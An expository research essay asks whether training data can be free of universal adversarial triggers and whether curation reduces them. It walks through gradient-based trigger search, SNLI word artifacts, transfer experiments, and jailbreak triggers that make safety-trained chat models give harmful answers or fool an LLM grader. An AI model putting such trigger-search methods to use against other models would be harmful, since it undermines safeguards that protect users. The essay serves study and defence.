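# Can a training dataset be free of adversarial triggers, and can curation keep them out of ordinary user input?

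## What the question asks

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a label, an answer or more text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It learns from examples rather than following rules written by its developers. The developers collect a training dataset, which in the simplest case is a set of labelled texts, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those examples. Developers train large general-purpose models in two stages, first pretraining them on a huge general corpus and then fine-tuning them on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour.

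A universal adversarial trigger (or trigger) is a sequence of tokens that pushes such a model towards a chosen output when someone attaches it to almost any input. Most adversarial attacks alter one particular input until the model gets it wrong. Because a trigger works across inputs, once one person finds and publishes it, anyone can paste it in without access to the model's internals.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined the idea as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the trigger *t* that solves

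*t*\* = argmin over *t* of E<sub>x∼P</sub> [ L(ỹ, f(*t*; *x*)) ]

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an input drawn from a distribution *P* (positive film reviews, for example), *t*; *x* is that input with the trigger *t* in front, and ỹ is the output the attacker wants. The loss L gets smaller as the model gives ỹ a higher probability. E averages that loss over inputs, and argmin picks the trigger with the smallest average. Averaging makes the trigger universal, because a string that worked on only one review would have a high average loss.

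Trying every string is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word triggers. Wallace and colleagues instead started from a dummy string, "the the the", put it in front of a batch of reviews and computed the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if the numbers representing each trigger word shifted slightly. From the gradient comes a cheap estimate of what swapping in any other word would do. The search tests the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Against one classifier of film reviews it arrived at "zoning tapping fiennes". With those three words in front, the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. ("Universal" describes the aim of the search, then, and not its success rate: nearly three in ten positive reviews still came out positive.)

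### Rogers's two claims

Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, argued that people who build language models should put far more thought into the data they train on. Triggers are one of several reasons given in the paper, and take up two short paragraphs. Because triggers found on one model often work on others, Rogers concluded that an attacker who uses them is exploiting the training data, not the model.

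The question concerns two claims: that it is "not clear if it is possible" to construct a dataset without such vulnerabilities, and that common sense suggests curating the training data so that the vulnerabilities are unlikely to occur in the natural distribution of user input.

Rogers's claim about possibility is that it is unknown whether a training dataset can be free of adversarial triggers. Rogers did not write that no such dataset exists, and a proof either way would settle the question. The claim about curation is advice based on the assumption that choices about data can change how likely an ordinary user is to stumble on a trigger. Rogers offered only common sense, and no experiment, to support this assumption.

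Rogers used "curation" for any choice about what goes into a dataset, at either stage of training, including choices about what the texts discuss, how their writers express themselves, and who is speaking to whom. On her account, even taking whatever text is easiest to get is curation. Rewriting a text before training on it also fits, since the rewritten version goes into the dataset. The advice therefore covers much more than deleting bad examples, and the failure of any one technique would not refute it. Rogers also allowed that changes to algorithms might work better than changes to data. She called that an empirical question and thought the two approaches complementary.

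She also answered in advance the objection that perfection is not possible. Most phenomena in language are rare, so no dataset can carry a strong signal about all of them, and balanced datasets have helped without solving the problem. She replied that improvement is still possible. She wrote that a doable next goal is a sentiment classifier that does as well as current ones, handles negation correctly and does not prejudge football fans as violent.

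That reply was about rare linguistic phenomena, and it applies only partly to triggers. If careful data work halves the number of ordinary messages that a model misreads, it also halves the resulting harm. But if it removes half of the triggers, an attacker can still use one that remains and share it with others.

### Vulnerable under which conditions

Strictly speaking a dataset cannot be vulnerable, because it produces no outputs. Models do, and a dataset becomes a model only by way of a learning method. Rogers described the effect of triggers as independent of the model, which is too strong: one trigger in the experiments of Wallace and colleagues succeeded on 14.2% of "why" questions with one reading-comprehension model and on 49.7% with another, although both had learned from the same data. Nor does vulnerability have to be the data's fault at all. *Adversarial examples from computational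 constraints* (2018), a theoretical paper, lists four possible reasons why every known classification algorithm is open to attack:

- no robust classifier exists;
- finding one takes too much training data;
- finding one takes too much computation;
- researchers have not yet hit on the right algorithm.

Only one of the four blames a shortage of data.

Anyone asking the question also has to name the unwanted behaviour. "Zoning tapping fiennes" makes a sentiment classifier label positive reviews as negative. Wallace and colleagues ran a separate search for the opposite direction, which returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", so a dataset might be free of triggers in one direction but not the other.

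The set of allowed inputs causes more trouble than either. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a small study on the same collection of 11,855 review sentences. Its search for triggers that read like English found "irredeemably disgusting garbage". When this phrase precedes a glowing review, the classifier outputs "negative", and a human reader might well agree. Even "bad bad bad" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports a similar problem in automated fact-checking, where eight of the 18 leading triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody". These words reverse the meaning of the claim, so a model that changes its verdict has not made a mistake.

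Researchers deal with this by restricting the inputs they consider. Wallace and colleagues used a word list to exclude sentiment words from their triggers. They also had to choose a trigger length. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%. A dataset that looks acceptable when tested with one-word triggers may therefore look terrible with ten-word triggers.

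The question must also require the model to be accurate, because otherwise a useless dataset would qualify. If every review in a dataset is labelled "positive", any ordinary learning method will produce a model that answers "positive" to every input. No added string can change that answer, so the dataset has no triggers, but the model gets every negative review wrong. Arockiaraj and colleagues make the requirement explicit for their own defence, saying that a robust model should first perform acceptably on unaltered text. The question is therefore whether, for a stated learning method, behaviour and set of allowed inputs, some dataset gives a model that is both accurate and free of triggers.

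### Three goals

Some notation helps from here on. Fix the learning method, the unwanted behaviour and the set *X* of allowed inputs, and write *f*<sub>D</sub> for the model that the method produces from dataset *D*. The trigger set of *D* is

T(*D*) = { *x* in *X* : *f*<sub>D</sub> shows the unwanted behaviour on *x* }

The set's members are whole inputs. A positive review with "zoning tapping fiennes" in front belongs to the set if the model misclassifies it, and a great many members contain those three words. It makes sense to write the set as a function of *D* because, according to *MINIMAL* (2021), one can mine triggers from either a model or its dataset.

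Natural input is what users send in ordinary use, when they are not trying to make the model fail. Call its distribution *U*. The trigger rate is the probability that such an input lands in the trigger set:

r(*D*) = Pr<sub>x∼U</sub> [ *x* in T(*D*) ]

With these in hand, "free of triggers" can mean three different things:

- **Emptiness.** T(*D*) has no members.
- **Costly search.** T(*D*) may have members, but no attacker with a given budget of queries, computing time or money finds one.
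- **Rarity.** T(*D*) may have members, even ones that are easy to find, but natural input almost never falls among them, so r(*D*) is tiny.

Requiring T(*D*) to be empty is strict. The review classifier above got 13.8% of positive reviews wrong with nothing attached to them, and if the unwanted behaviour is "a positive review comes out negative", all of those reviews belong to T(*D*). Rogers's doubt was about the milder requirement that no universal trigger exists. A trigger set can meet that requirement without being empty if it contains only scattered mistakes that have no string in common.

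The idea of relying on a search that takes too much computation comes from cryptography. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break the encryption of a long message with a short key, but people still rely on such encryption because real attackers have limited computing power. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) applies this idea to machine learning and defines robustness in terms of a game that no attacker from a given class can win with a probability much above some base value. Harmful inputs can still exist under this definition, as long as finding them is infeasible.

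An empty trigger set secures the other two goals, difficult search and rarity. Difficult search also implies rarity, because an attacker can always draw natural inputs at random and test them. If the trigger rate is *r*, the chance of having hit the trigger set after *n* draws is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. At a trigger rate of one in a thousand, 5,000 draws succeed with a probability above 99%. So a model that withstands a budget of *n* queries must have a trigger rate well below 1/*n*, at least if the attacker can recognise a success. Rarity doesn't imply difficult search, because a deliberate search can find triggers in minutes even when the trigger rate is tiny.

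A recent experiment comes close to showing that combination. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text by giving a probability for each possible answer. For each dataset, they tried up to 5,000 suffixes, scoring each on ten documents. The suffixes could be at most 32 tokens long and could not name the subject of the question. Using one suffix per dataset, they flipped Jev's answers on 114 of 264 documents not used in the search. None of the 264 answers flipped without a suffix or with a neutral note in its place.

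The zero for untouched documents means little by itself, because Liu and colleagues had picked documents that Jev classified correctly and confidently. The neutral note is a better comparison, but a true rate of about 1% could still produce zero out of 264, and the documents came from public benchmarks, not real users. Still, the gap between 0% and 43% shows that finding no failures on ordinary text is a poor guide to what a determined search will find.

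Some triggers are ordinary English, unlike "zoning tapping fiennes", which no reviewer will ever write by accident. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added plain English sentences to maths problems and tested DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step. The most effective kind, a question in the style of "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", doubled the model's error rate. When a problem counted as failed if any of three added sentences misled the model, errors rose from 1.50% to 4.50%. These numbers are small, and a trigger that fails on more than nine problems in ten is "universal" only in a loose sense. But a pupil checking homework could easily type that question, so the trigger rate for such a string is no longer negligible.

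Curation changes *D*, and therefore which strings act as triggers. It does not change what users type, at least in the short run, though Rogers expected that over the years the systems people use will affect how they write. *Mid-Think* (2026) gives a harmless example of a trigger that depends on training data. Several families of reasoning models learned from worked solutions that began with "Okay", and in those models "Okay" switches on longer reasoning. In one of them, answers after "Okay" were more than twice as long as answers after "We". In a model whose training solutions began with "We need", the switch was "We" instead. Because triggers depend on the data, an attacker who can write into a training set can plant one, and developers can change the data to take triggers out. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues added 20,000 examples to the 160,000 used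 to train a model that grades answers. On one test set, this reduced how often the model accepted the empty phrase "Thought process:" as a correct answer from 10.9% to 2.0% of cases.

Curation can therefore lower the trigger rate by shrinking T(*D*) or by shifting it towards inputs that nobody sends. Shifting can work even if T(*D*) grows. If curation replaces one common trigger phrase with a thousand strings of gibberish, ordinary users are better off, but an attacker could find any of a thousand triggers instead of just one.

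## Whether triggers come from the data or from the model

Curation can shrink or change the set of triggers only to the extent that the training data determine which strings act as triggers. Rogers thought they determine this almost entirely: "it is the training data that gets 'hacked', not the model." Researchers have tested two consequences of her view. Someone with the dataset but no access to the model should be able to write working triggers, and a trigger found on one model should also work on others trained on the same data.

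### Words that predict a label

The best evidence for Rogers's view comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" means it cannot be, and "neutral" means it might or might not be. Given the premise "A man plays a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is making music" is entailed, "A man is asleep" is a contradiction and "A man is playing for his friends" is neutral.

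The premises came from photo captions, and paid workers wrote hypotheses to fit the requested labels. A quick way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to write that nobody is there, or that they are all sleeping. Such habits leave artifacts in the data, words that predict the label even without the premise. *MINIMAL* cites earlier studies in which a classifier given only the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right, compared with about a third for random guessing.

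Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is a way of finding such words. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

In an invented dataset of 900 hypotheses, 300 for each label, "nobody" appears in 30 hypotheses, 27 of them contradictions. By chance, a third of the 30, or ten, would be contradictions. The word occurs with that label 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, so its PMI is the natural logarithm of 2.7, about 0.99. If "man" appears in 90 hypotheses, 30 per label, its ratio is 1 and its PMI is zero.

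The score can overrate rare words. A word that appears only once in the dataset, in a contradiction, gets a ratio of 3, which is higher than the ratio for "nobody". The usual remedy is to add a constant to every count before computing the ratio. With 100 added, the rare word has counts of 101, 100 and 100, so it looks almost evenly spread across the three classes.

Wallace and colleagues searched for single-word triggers to put in front of SNLI hypotheses. Adding "nobody" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 0.15%, and the model classified 99.43% of those pairs as contradictions. They then ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by its PMI with each label, after adding 100 to the counts. "Nobody" had the highest score for contradiction. "Cats" and "sleeping" were at the 99.99th percentile, and none of the ten triggers listed for that label ranked below the 97th.

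They also ran the test in the other direction, which is more convincing. They took words with very high PMI for contradiction straight from the data, without a search, and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. The same model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker could have found these words by counting words in SNLI, without running the model.

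The match is much weaker for the other labels. Of the ten triggers meant to produce "entailment", five ranked below the 85th percentile, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd. Those triggers also hardly worked. The best words for attacking contradiction pairs lowered accuracy by only about 8 to 19 points on average. In the model whose predictions Wallace and colleagues broke down by label, the pairs whose predicted label changed became neutral instead of entailment.

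Wallace and colleagues suspected that this comes from a different bias. Models trained on SNLI tend to predict entailment when the premise and the hypothesis share many words, and a fixed trigger can't raise that overlap because it has to work for every premise. If they are right, a dataset can contain a strong artifact that no universal trigger can exploit, so the number of artifacts in a dataset is an unreliable guide to the number of triggers.

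The correlation also does not fully explain the model's behaviour. SNLI contains plenty of contradictions with "nobody" in them, but hardly any strings like "nobody A man is making music", so the data do not determine how a model should label such a string. Something in the way these models learn lets one word outweigh the rest of the sentence and the entire premise. Wallace and colleagues attribute the success of triggers to failures of both model and data, a more cautious conclusion than Rogers drew from their work.

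### Where word counts stop explaining

The SNLI result did not hold on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, where each question is about a paragraph and the answer is a run of words in it. The attacker chooses a target answer, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where", and the search picks the words around it. The attacker then adds the whole string to the paragraph. The attack succeeds only if the model returns exactly the target answer.

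Wallace and colleagues tested whether dataset statistics could replace the search. They computed the PMI between the question type and the four words on either side of each correct answer in the dataset. For each question type, they built twenty strings by drawing at random from the ten words with the highest PMI, then kept the best string. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the attacked model, a reading-comprehension system called BiDAF, returned the planted answer.

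| Type of question | Planted answer alone | With high-PMI words around it | With searched words around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 |

The high-PMI words added almost nothing, except on "who" questions. The trigger found by search for "why" questions contains "because", which has the highest PMI of any word before the answer to such a question, but it also contains "why" and "how", which never occur within four words before such an answer.

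This does not rule out the data as a source of the triggers, because PMI captures very little of what a model can learn from a dataset. For example, it ignores word order. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the planted answer, the average success of the "why" trigger fell from 31.6% to 1.7%, although a "who" trigger only fell from 34.4% to 27.8%. They also cut every question down to its first word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then succeeded on all of the "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96% of the "why" questions. These models rely heavily on finding something of the right type, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". A model could easily learn to do this from paragraphs that contain only one date, and counting neighbouring words would not reveal it.

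A study of consumer contracts falls between the two cases. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) tried to make a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service label those clauses as fair. Their dataset had 100 contracts with 20,417 clauses, about nine fair ones for every unfair one. An eight-token trigger found by search cut accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. Eight words chosen from data statistics alone cut it to around 60%.

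The eight words with the highest PMI lowered accuracy only to about 76%. The more effective words came from ranking by local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by how often the word and the label occur together, so rare words rank lower. In the invented dataset above, "nobody" has a lower PMI than the one-off word, but its local mutual information is about 24 times as high.

Word statistics therefore gave Xu and colleagues 20 of a possible 63 points, roughly a third. The rest could still come from the data. They had fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a model pretrained on a large body of other legal text, and counting words in 100 contracts cannot detect what the model learned from that earlier text. Rogers's phrase "the training data" covers both pretraining and fine-tuning, so an attacker or curator who examines only the fine-tuning set misses the larger part of it.

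Simple statistics have so far explained even less about triggers for models that write text. Wallace and colleagues searched for a six-token string that would make GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text. With the string they found, 63 of 100 samples from the smallest version of the model contained an explicitly racist statement. The string includes the name of an ethnic group, but that word alone produced such statements in only 2% of samples, and the string still worked when other groups' names replaced it. GPT-2 must have learned racist language from its training text, but Wallace and colleagues found no artifact that explains why this particular gibberish elicits it.

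Gibberish triggers are weak evidence of a quirk in the model, though. Arockiaraj and colleagues attribute the gibberish to the search method, which updates each token of a trigger separately and so tends to produce nonsense.

### Triggers found without the data

If attackers exploit the data, we might expect an attacker without the data to do worse. *MINIMAL* tested this with a two-step search. The first step starts from "the the the" and keeps swapping words to make the model as confident as possible in one label. The resulting strings, such as "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall" for positive film reviews, stand in for real examples. The second step searches for a trigger that works on these strings, with much the same method that Wallace and colleagues used on real texts.

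On a sentiment classifier, a three-word trigger found without any data cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as a trigger found with real reviews. On SNLI, the search without data again found "nobody".

*MINIMAL* then examined the words in the artificial texts and found that they have low entropy, which means that knowing the word leaves little doubt about the label. For a given word *x* and labels *y* the measure is

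H = − Σ<sub>y</sub> p(*y* | *x*) log<sub>2</sub> p(*y* | *x*)

A word spread evenly over three labels has the maximum entropy, 1.58 bits. The invented "nobody", which appears in 27 contradictions, two neutral hypotheses and one entailment, has an entropy of 0.56 bits. The words also tended to have high PMI for their own label, but their average percentile on SNLI was between 68 and 71, well below the 97 and above for the triggers that produce contradictions.

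*MINIMAL* concluded from this that one can mine a model or its dataset for triggers equally well, and that artifacts in a dataset make the model insecure. The first conclusion goes a little too far. The experiments show that searching the model works as well as searching with both the model and the data, but they don't show that word statistics alone work as well as either. On the second, a trained model has absorbed the statistics of its data, so a trigger found in the model may have come from the data, but it may also have come from elsewhere.

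Other work explains triggers by geometry. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that adding one faint pattern to almost any photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. They traced this to the classifier's decision boundaries, the surfaces at which it switches from one label to another. If the boundaries near many different images run in related directions, the same small change can move many images across them. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) examined GPT-2, which represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The triggers' vectors lay close to those of the text the attacker wanted and of other sentences with a similar meaning. GPT-2 may therefore be processing something like a meaningful racist prompt when a person sees only nonsense.

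This would explain the finding that longer triggers work better, since more tokens can approximate a meaning more closely. It is also compatible with Rogers's account, because training on data put the vectors and boundaries where they are. The geometry describes how a trigger works but leaves open where it came from.

### Triggers that change the meaning

Some of these attacks may not expose a fault in the data or the model, because the trigger changes what the text means. Negation words did this in the fact-checking experiments reprinted in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*.

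*Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (2020), the paper in which those experiments first appeared, therefore changed the search so that it favoured triggers which leave the meaning of the claim alone. It then had GPT-2 write new, fluent claims that contained a trigger and kept the original label. The fact-checking model performed 23.8% worse on these than on the original claims. So there was a real weakness underneath, and the paper reports that the meaning-preserving triggers kept their potency. But 23.8% is a long way from the near-total collapse on SNLI, where nobody had imposed such a condition. (The tasks and models differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.)

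The same doubt applies to some of the SNLI triggers. When "sad" is added before "A man is making music", a reader may well take the new sentence to be about a sad man. A photo caption that does not mention his mood no longer entails it, so "neutral" becomes the correct label. Wallace and colleagues counted that answer as an error, and it occurred with 94.19% of the entailed hypotheses. "No" and "nobody" could be read as negations. "Tv" is harder to explain this way, because it neither negates the sentence nor adds anything intelligible about the man, yet it caused more errors than "no" did. *MINIMAL*'s main trigger for sentiment was "useless endurance useless", so part of the fall to 9.6% must come from the classifier reacting sensibly to an insult.

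A word like "useless" changes the output of any competent model trained on any decent dataset, because it changes the meaning of the text. Counting such words as triggers overstates how well triggers transfer between models and how much they come from the data.

### What transfer can prove

Rogers based her conclusion on the transfer of triggers between models, and described triggers as forcing models to "always output a certain prediction". "Always" is an overstatement, since the "why" trigger discussed above worked better on some models than on others. Similarly, a "who" trigger for SQuAD succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model it was generated for, but only 4.2% of the time on one of the others.

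Some of what a trigger search finds is specific to one training run. Wallace and colleagues trained a second copy of the attacked model with the same data and design, changing only the random seed that sets its starting point, and searched for triggers that worked on both copies. The new "who" trigger did worse than the first on the original model, at 34.4%, but it succeeded 33.5% of the time on a model that reads words letter by letter, up from 15.4% for the first trigger. Using both copies also helped on most of the other pairings, though not for "why" questions. Whatever only the first trigger exploited was an accident of one run, so no amount of work on the dataset would have found it.

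A trigger that still works after the seed changes could have several causes. Wallace and colleagues noted that all the models they attacked on a given task had learned from the same dataset. Those models also shared the task and broadly similar training procedures, and some used the same word vectors, already trained on other text. Any of these could explain why a trigger transfers between two of the models. Changing the architecture (the design of the model) while keeping the data fixed can show that a trigger doesn't depend on one architecture, but showing that it depends on the data would require changing the data.

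Testing whether a trigger comes from the data or from the model requires a crossed experiment, with at least two architectures, A and B, and two datasets for the same task, 1 and 2. Training each architecture on each dataset gives four models. The experimenter finds a trigger on A1, which is architecture A trained on dataset 1, and tries it on the other three models.

| Model tested | What it shares with A1 | If triggers follow the data | If triggers follow the architecture |
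|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Dataset | Works | Fails |
| A2 | Architecture | Fails | Works |
| B2 | Neither | Fails | Fails |

A trigger that also works on B2 must exploit something common to all four models, such as the pretrained word vectors or the plain meaning of the words. If a trigger fails even on a second A1 trained with a new random seed, it is specific to its own training run. Because individual triggers vary so much, the experimenter would have to repeat all this with several seeds per model and with triggers found on each of the four. Wallace and colleagues tested only the first row.

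*Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) describes an attack that builds its trigger from training data without touching the model under attack. The experiment gave the attacker one part of a collection of small photographs and trained the victim's model on another part, so the data differed but came from the same source. Even when the two parts had no pictures in common, the trigger succeeded 93.88% of the time on a collection with ten classes of object and 75.81% of the time on one with a hundred. With a hundred classes, the success rate ranged from 39% to 99%, depending on which parts the attacker and the victim had.

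If text behaves the same way, the individual examples in a dataset matter less than the process that produced them. Replacing half of SNLI with new hypotheses written by the same workers under the same instructions would presumably leave "nobody" as effective a trigger as before. Other image studies have deliberately altered a dataset while keeping the training procedure the same, which is a more direct test.

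For language models, the "Okay" and "We" switches in *Mid-Think* come closest to showing that triggers follow the training data, as Rogers would predict. But those models came from different developers and differed in more than their opening words.

### Models with safety training

Many recent tests of transfer use chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, where a trigger is a string that makes the model give a harmful answer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 openly available models and found that triggers transferred inconsistently between them, although earlier work had suggested that transfer was almost routine. For three of the models, triggers found on other models produced no increase in harmful answers. Triggers did not even transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

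A second experiment in the paper keeps the architecture and pretraining data constant and varies only the later training, which Wallace and colleagues did not do. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the plain version of the smaller Llama 2, which has had no safety training, on different sets of example conversations. They compared these with Meta's chat version of the same model. Meta had trained that version on examples to copy and also with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better.

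Without any trigger, the models looked about equally safe. Across five sets of harmful requests, Meta's version gave no harmful answers. A copy fine-tuned on answers written by Meta's version gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, and two other copies did so 2.1% and 4.8% of the time. But the search found effective triggers for the fine-tuned copies within its first few steps, while its progress against Meta's version was slow and erratic.

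The copy trained on answers from Meta's version, which resists this attack, learned to refuse as that model does but did not acquire its resistance. Whatever makes Meta's version hard to attack was missing from that set of examples.

The comparison also can't show that the outcome depends on the training method and not on the data, because both changed together. Judgements about pairs of answers are a different kind of data from example conversations, and Meta had its own collection of both. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same base model by both methods, using the same requests and the same people's opinions of the answers.

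The failed attacks also don't show that the resistant models have no triggers, and Meade and colleagues say they are not claiming this. They used one search method and gave each search at most 24 hours. Their experiments measured how much compute a search takes, and for some models it took more than they could use. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), replaced "not universal" with "not consistently transferable", which fits the results better. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the models people use now.

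Data do have some influence on how well safety training holds up. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened safety training and the choice of examples made a difference. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that some triggers evoke traits found in ordinary, harmless data, such as a particular style of answering, though they could not recognise such a trait in other triggers. A developer screening a dataset for harmful content would have no reason to remove any of these harmless examples.

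## Removing misleading word patterns from labelled datasets

If "nobody" works as a trigger because it nearly always comes with the label "contradiction" in SNLI, the obvious fix is to balance the dataset, which means adding, editing or removing examples until chosen features no longer predict the label. Balancing follows Rogers's advice literally, because it changes only the data and not the model or the learning algorithm. Most researchers who have tried it wanted better accuracy on hard examples, and few of them tested for triggers.

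### Competency problems

Anyone who wants to remove misleading patterns first has to say which patterns mislead. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, gave a sweeping answer: in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label. With *k* possible labels, this means that

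p(*y* | *x*) = 1/*k* for every word *x* and label *y*

For "amazing" to give no hint of the label in a two-label sentiment task, half of the reviews containing it would have to be negative. In real reviews the word is mostly positive, and Gardner and colleagues agree that a classifier can use this to predict labels. But they think the pattern reflects how often people use the word in praise, and that using it is little evidence that a machine understands the surrounding sentence. "Amazing" also appears after "not" and in sarcasm, and a competent reader takes that into account.

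A competency problem is therefore a standard for data meant to teach or test understanding. It does not describe what people write.

### How a slight preference becomes an artifact

Gardner and colleagues then modelled how people with ordinary biases collect data for such a task. In the model, a collector draws candidate examples from an unbiased pool, in which a given word appears equally often with positive and negative labels. When the word appears in a negative example, the collector rejects that example with probability *r* and draws another. They don't claim that people work this way, only that the resulting datasets have a similar bias.

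Let *f* be the share of candidates that contain the word. A candidate contains it and is positive with probability *f*/2. With probability *fr*/2, the collector rejects the candidate and starts again, facing the same chances as before. The probability that the example finally kept is positive and contains the word therefore satisfies

P(positive, word) = *f*/2 + (*fr*/2) × P(positive, word)

and so equals *f*/(2 − *fr*). The probability that the kept example contains the word at all satisfies

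P(word) = *f*/2 + *f*(1 − *r*)/2 + (*fr*/2) × P(word)

and equals (2*f* − *fr*)/(2 − *fr*). Dividing one by the other gives

P(positive | word) = 1/(2 − *r*)

Without any rejection, the probability that an example with "amazing" is labelled positive is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as the rejection rate *r* for negative examples with the word approaches 1. Suppose collectors start with 100 positive and 100 negative candidates containing the word and reject one in five of the negative ones. All 100 positive examples and 80 negative ones remain, so the probability is 100/180, or about 0.556.

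In a dataset with *n* occurrences of the word, the observed share of positive labels has a mean of 1/(2 − *r*) and a variance of (1 − *r*)/((2 − *r*)² *n*). (The variance formula in *Competency Problems* squares the fraction (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)², apparently by mistake, since the variance of a binomial share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.) Only the variance depends on *n*, so collecting ten times as much data by the same process gives a more precise estimate of 0.556 but does not move the mean closer to 0.5.

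Hiring more people to write the examples helps if their habits differ, since one writer's preferences then offset another's. It does not help with habits they share, including those the instructions encourage, such as writing "nobody" in SNLI.

### Testing a dataset for artifacts

The same model gives a test for artifacts. If *p̂* is the share of a word's occurrences that carry a certain label, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected without bias (one half for two labels, one third for three), the test computes

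z = (*p̂* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √( *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *n* )

A large *z* means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among thousands of words, some will by chance look biased, so Gardner and colleagues divided their 1% significance level by the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary. A word then counts as an artifact only if its *z* exceeds about 4.96.

With two labels, *p̂* has to exceed 0.5 + *z*/(2√*n*). The table shows what this means for words of different frequency.

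| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label needed to count as an artifact | Rejection rate that gives this share on average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67.5% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 55.5% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 51.8% | 7% |
| 200,000 | 50.6% | 2% |

If a collector rejects one in five negative examples containing "amazing", the bias becomes detectable after about 2,000 occurrences of the word. The bias is there from the start, but in a small dataset it is hard to tell from chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore expect larger datasets to show more artifacts, and a random 24% of SNLI did show far fewer than the full dataset.

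PMI ignores this difference in evidence, which is why it ranked the one-off word above "nobody" in the invented dataset. The *z*-test reverses the order, giving about 1.4 for the one-off word and 6.6 for "nobody". (At such low counts the formula is only a rough approximation.)

But a common word can also have a large *z* when its correlation with a label is weak. In a bigger dataset, a word that occurred 10,000 times, with 37% of those occurrences in neutral examples, would score 7.8, more than "nobody", although it hardly favours any label. In SNLI the two words with the highest scores for "neutral" were "for" and "to", yet putting "to" in front of a hypothesis is unlikely to defeat a classifier. The test is good for counting artifacts but a poor guide to which of them make good triggers.

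Models do learn these weaker correlations. Gardner and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained model on one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the probability the model gave that label on the 50 words with the highest *z* and on the 50 with the lowest. The probability was higher for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, so these numbers may not carry over to whole sentences. But they suggest that a model can rely slightly on many words at once, and a search for multi-word triggers could combine these small effects.

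### Editing examples

One way to balance a dataset is to have people change a few words in existing examples and relabel the results. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this removes the correlation between a word and a label. It depends on the edit sensitivity *s*, the probability that an edit changes the label, given that the word is in the edited text.

The idea is easiest to see for a word that the editor leaves in place. If a share *p* of the original examples with this word are positive, the share among the edited ones is

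*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

When *s* is one half, this comes to one half whatever *p* was, because the new label is equally likely to be positive or negative regardless of the old one. The bias is unchanged when *s* is 0 and reversed when *s* is 1, so in the second case a word that was positive 60% of the time becomes negative 60% of the time. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise editors to change the label about half the time. Their proof allows two other ways to get unbiased data, but neither is useful. One is to start with unbiased data, and the other is to flip every feature, which would mean adding every missing word in the language to every text.

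The proof also assumes that a word's presence, its chance of being edited and its edit sensitivity are independent of each other and across words. People editing real sentences can't meet this assumption, since deleting "not" will usually change the label and deleting "very" usually won't. If the assumptions fail, editing can add bias to a dataset that had none, so Gardner and colleagues offer the result as a guideline and recommend checking the edited data for artifacts.

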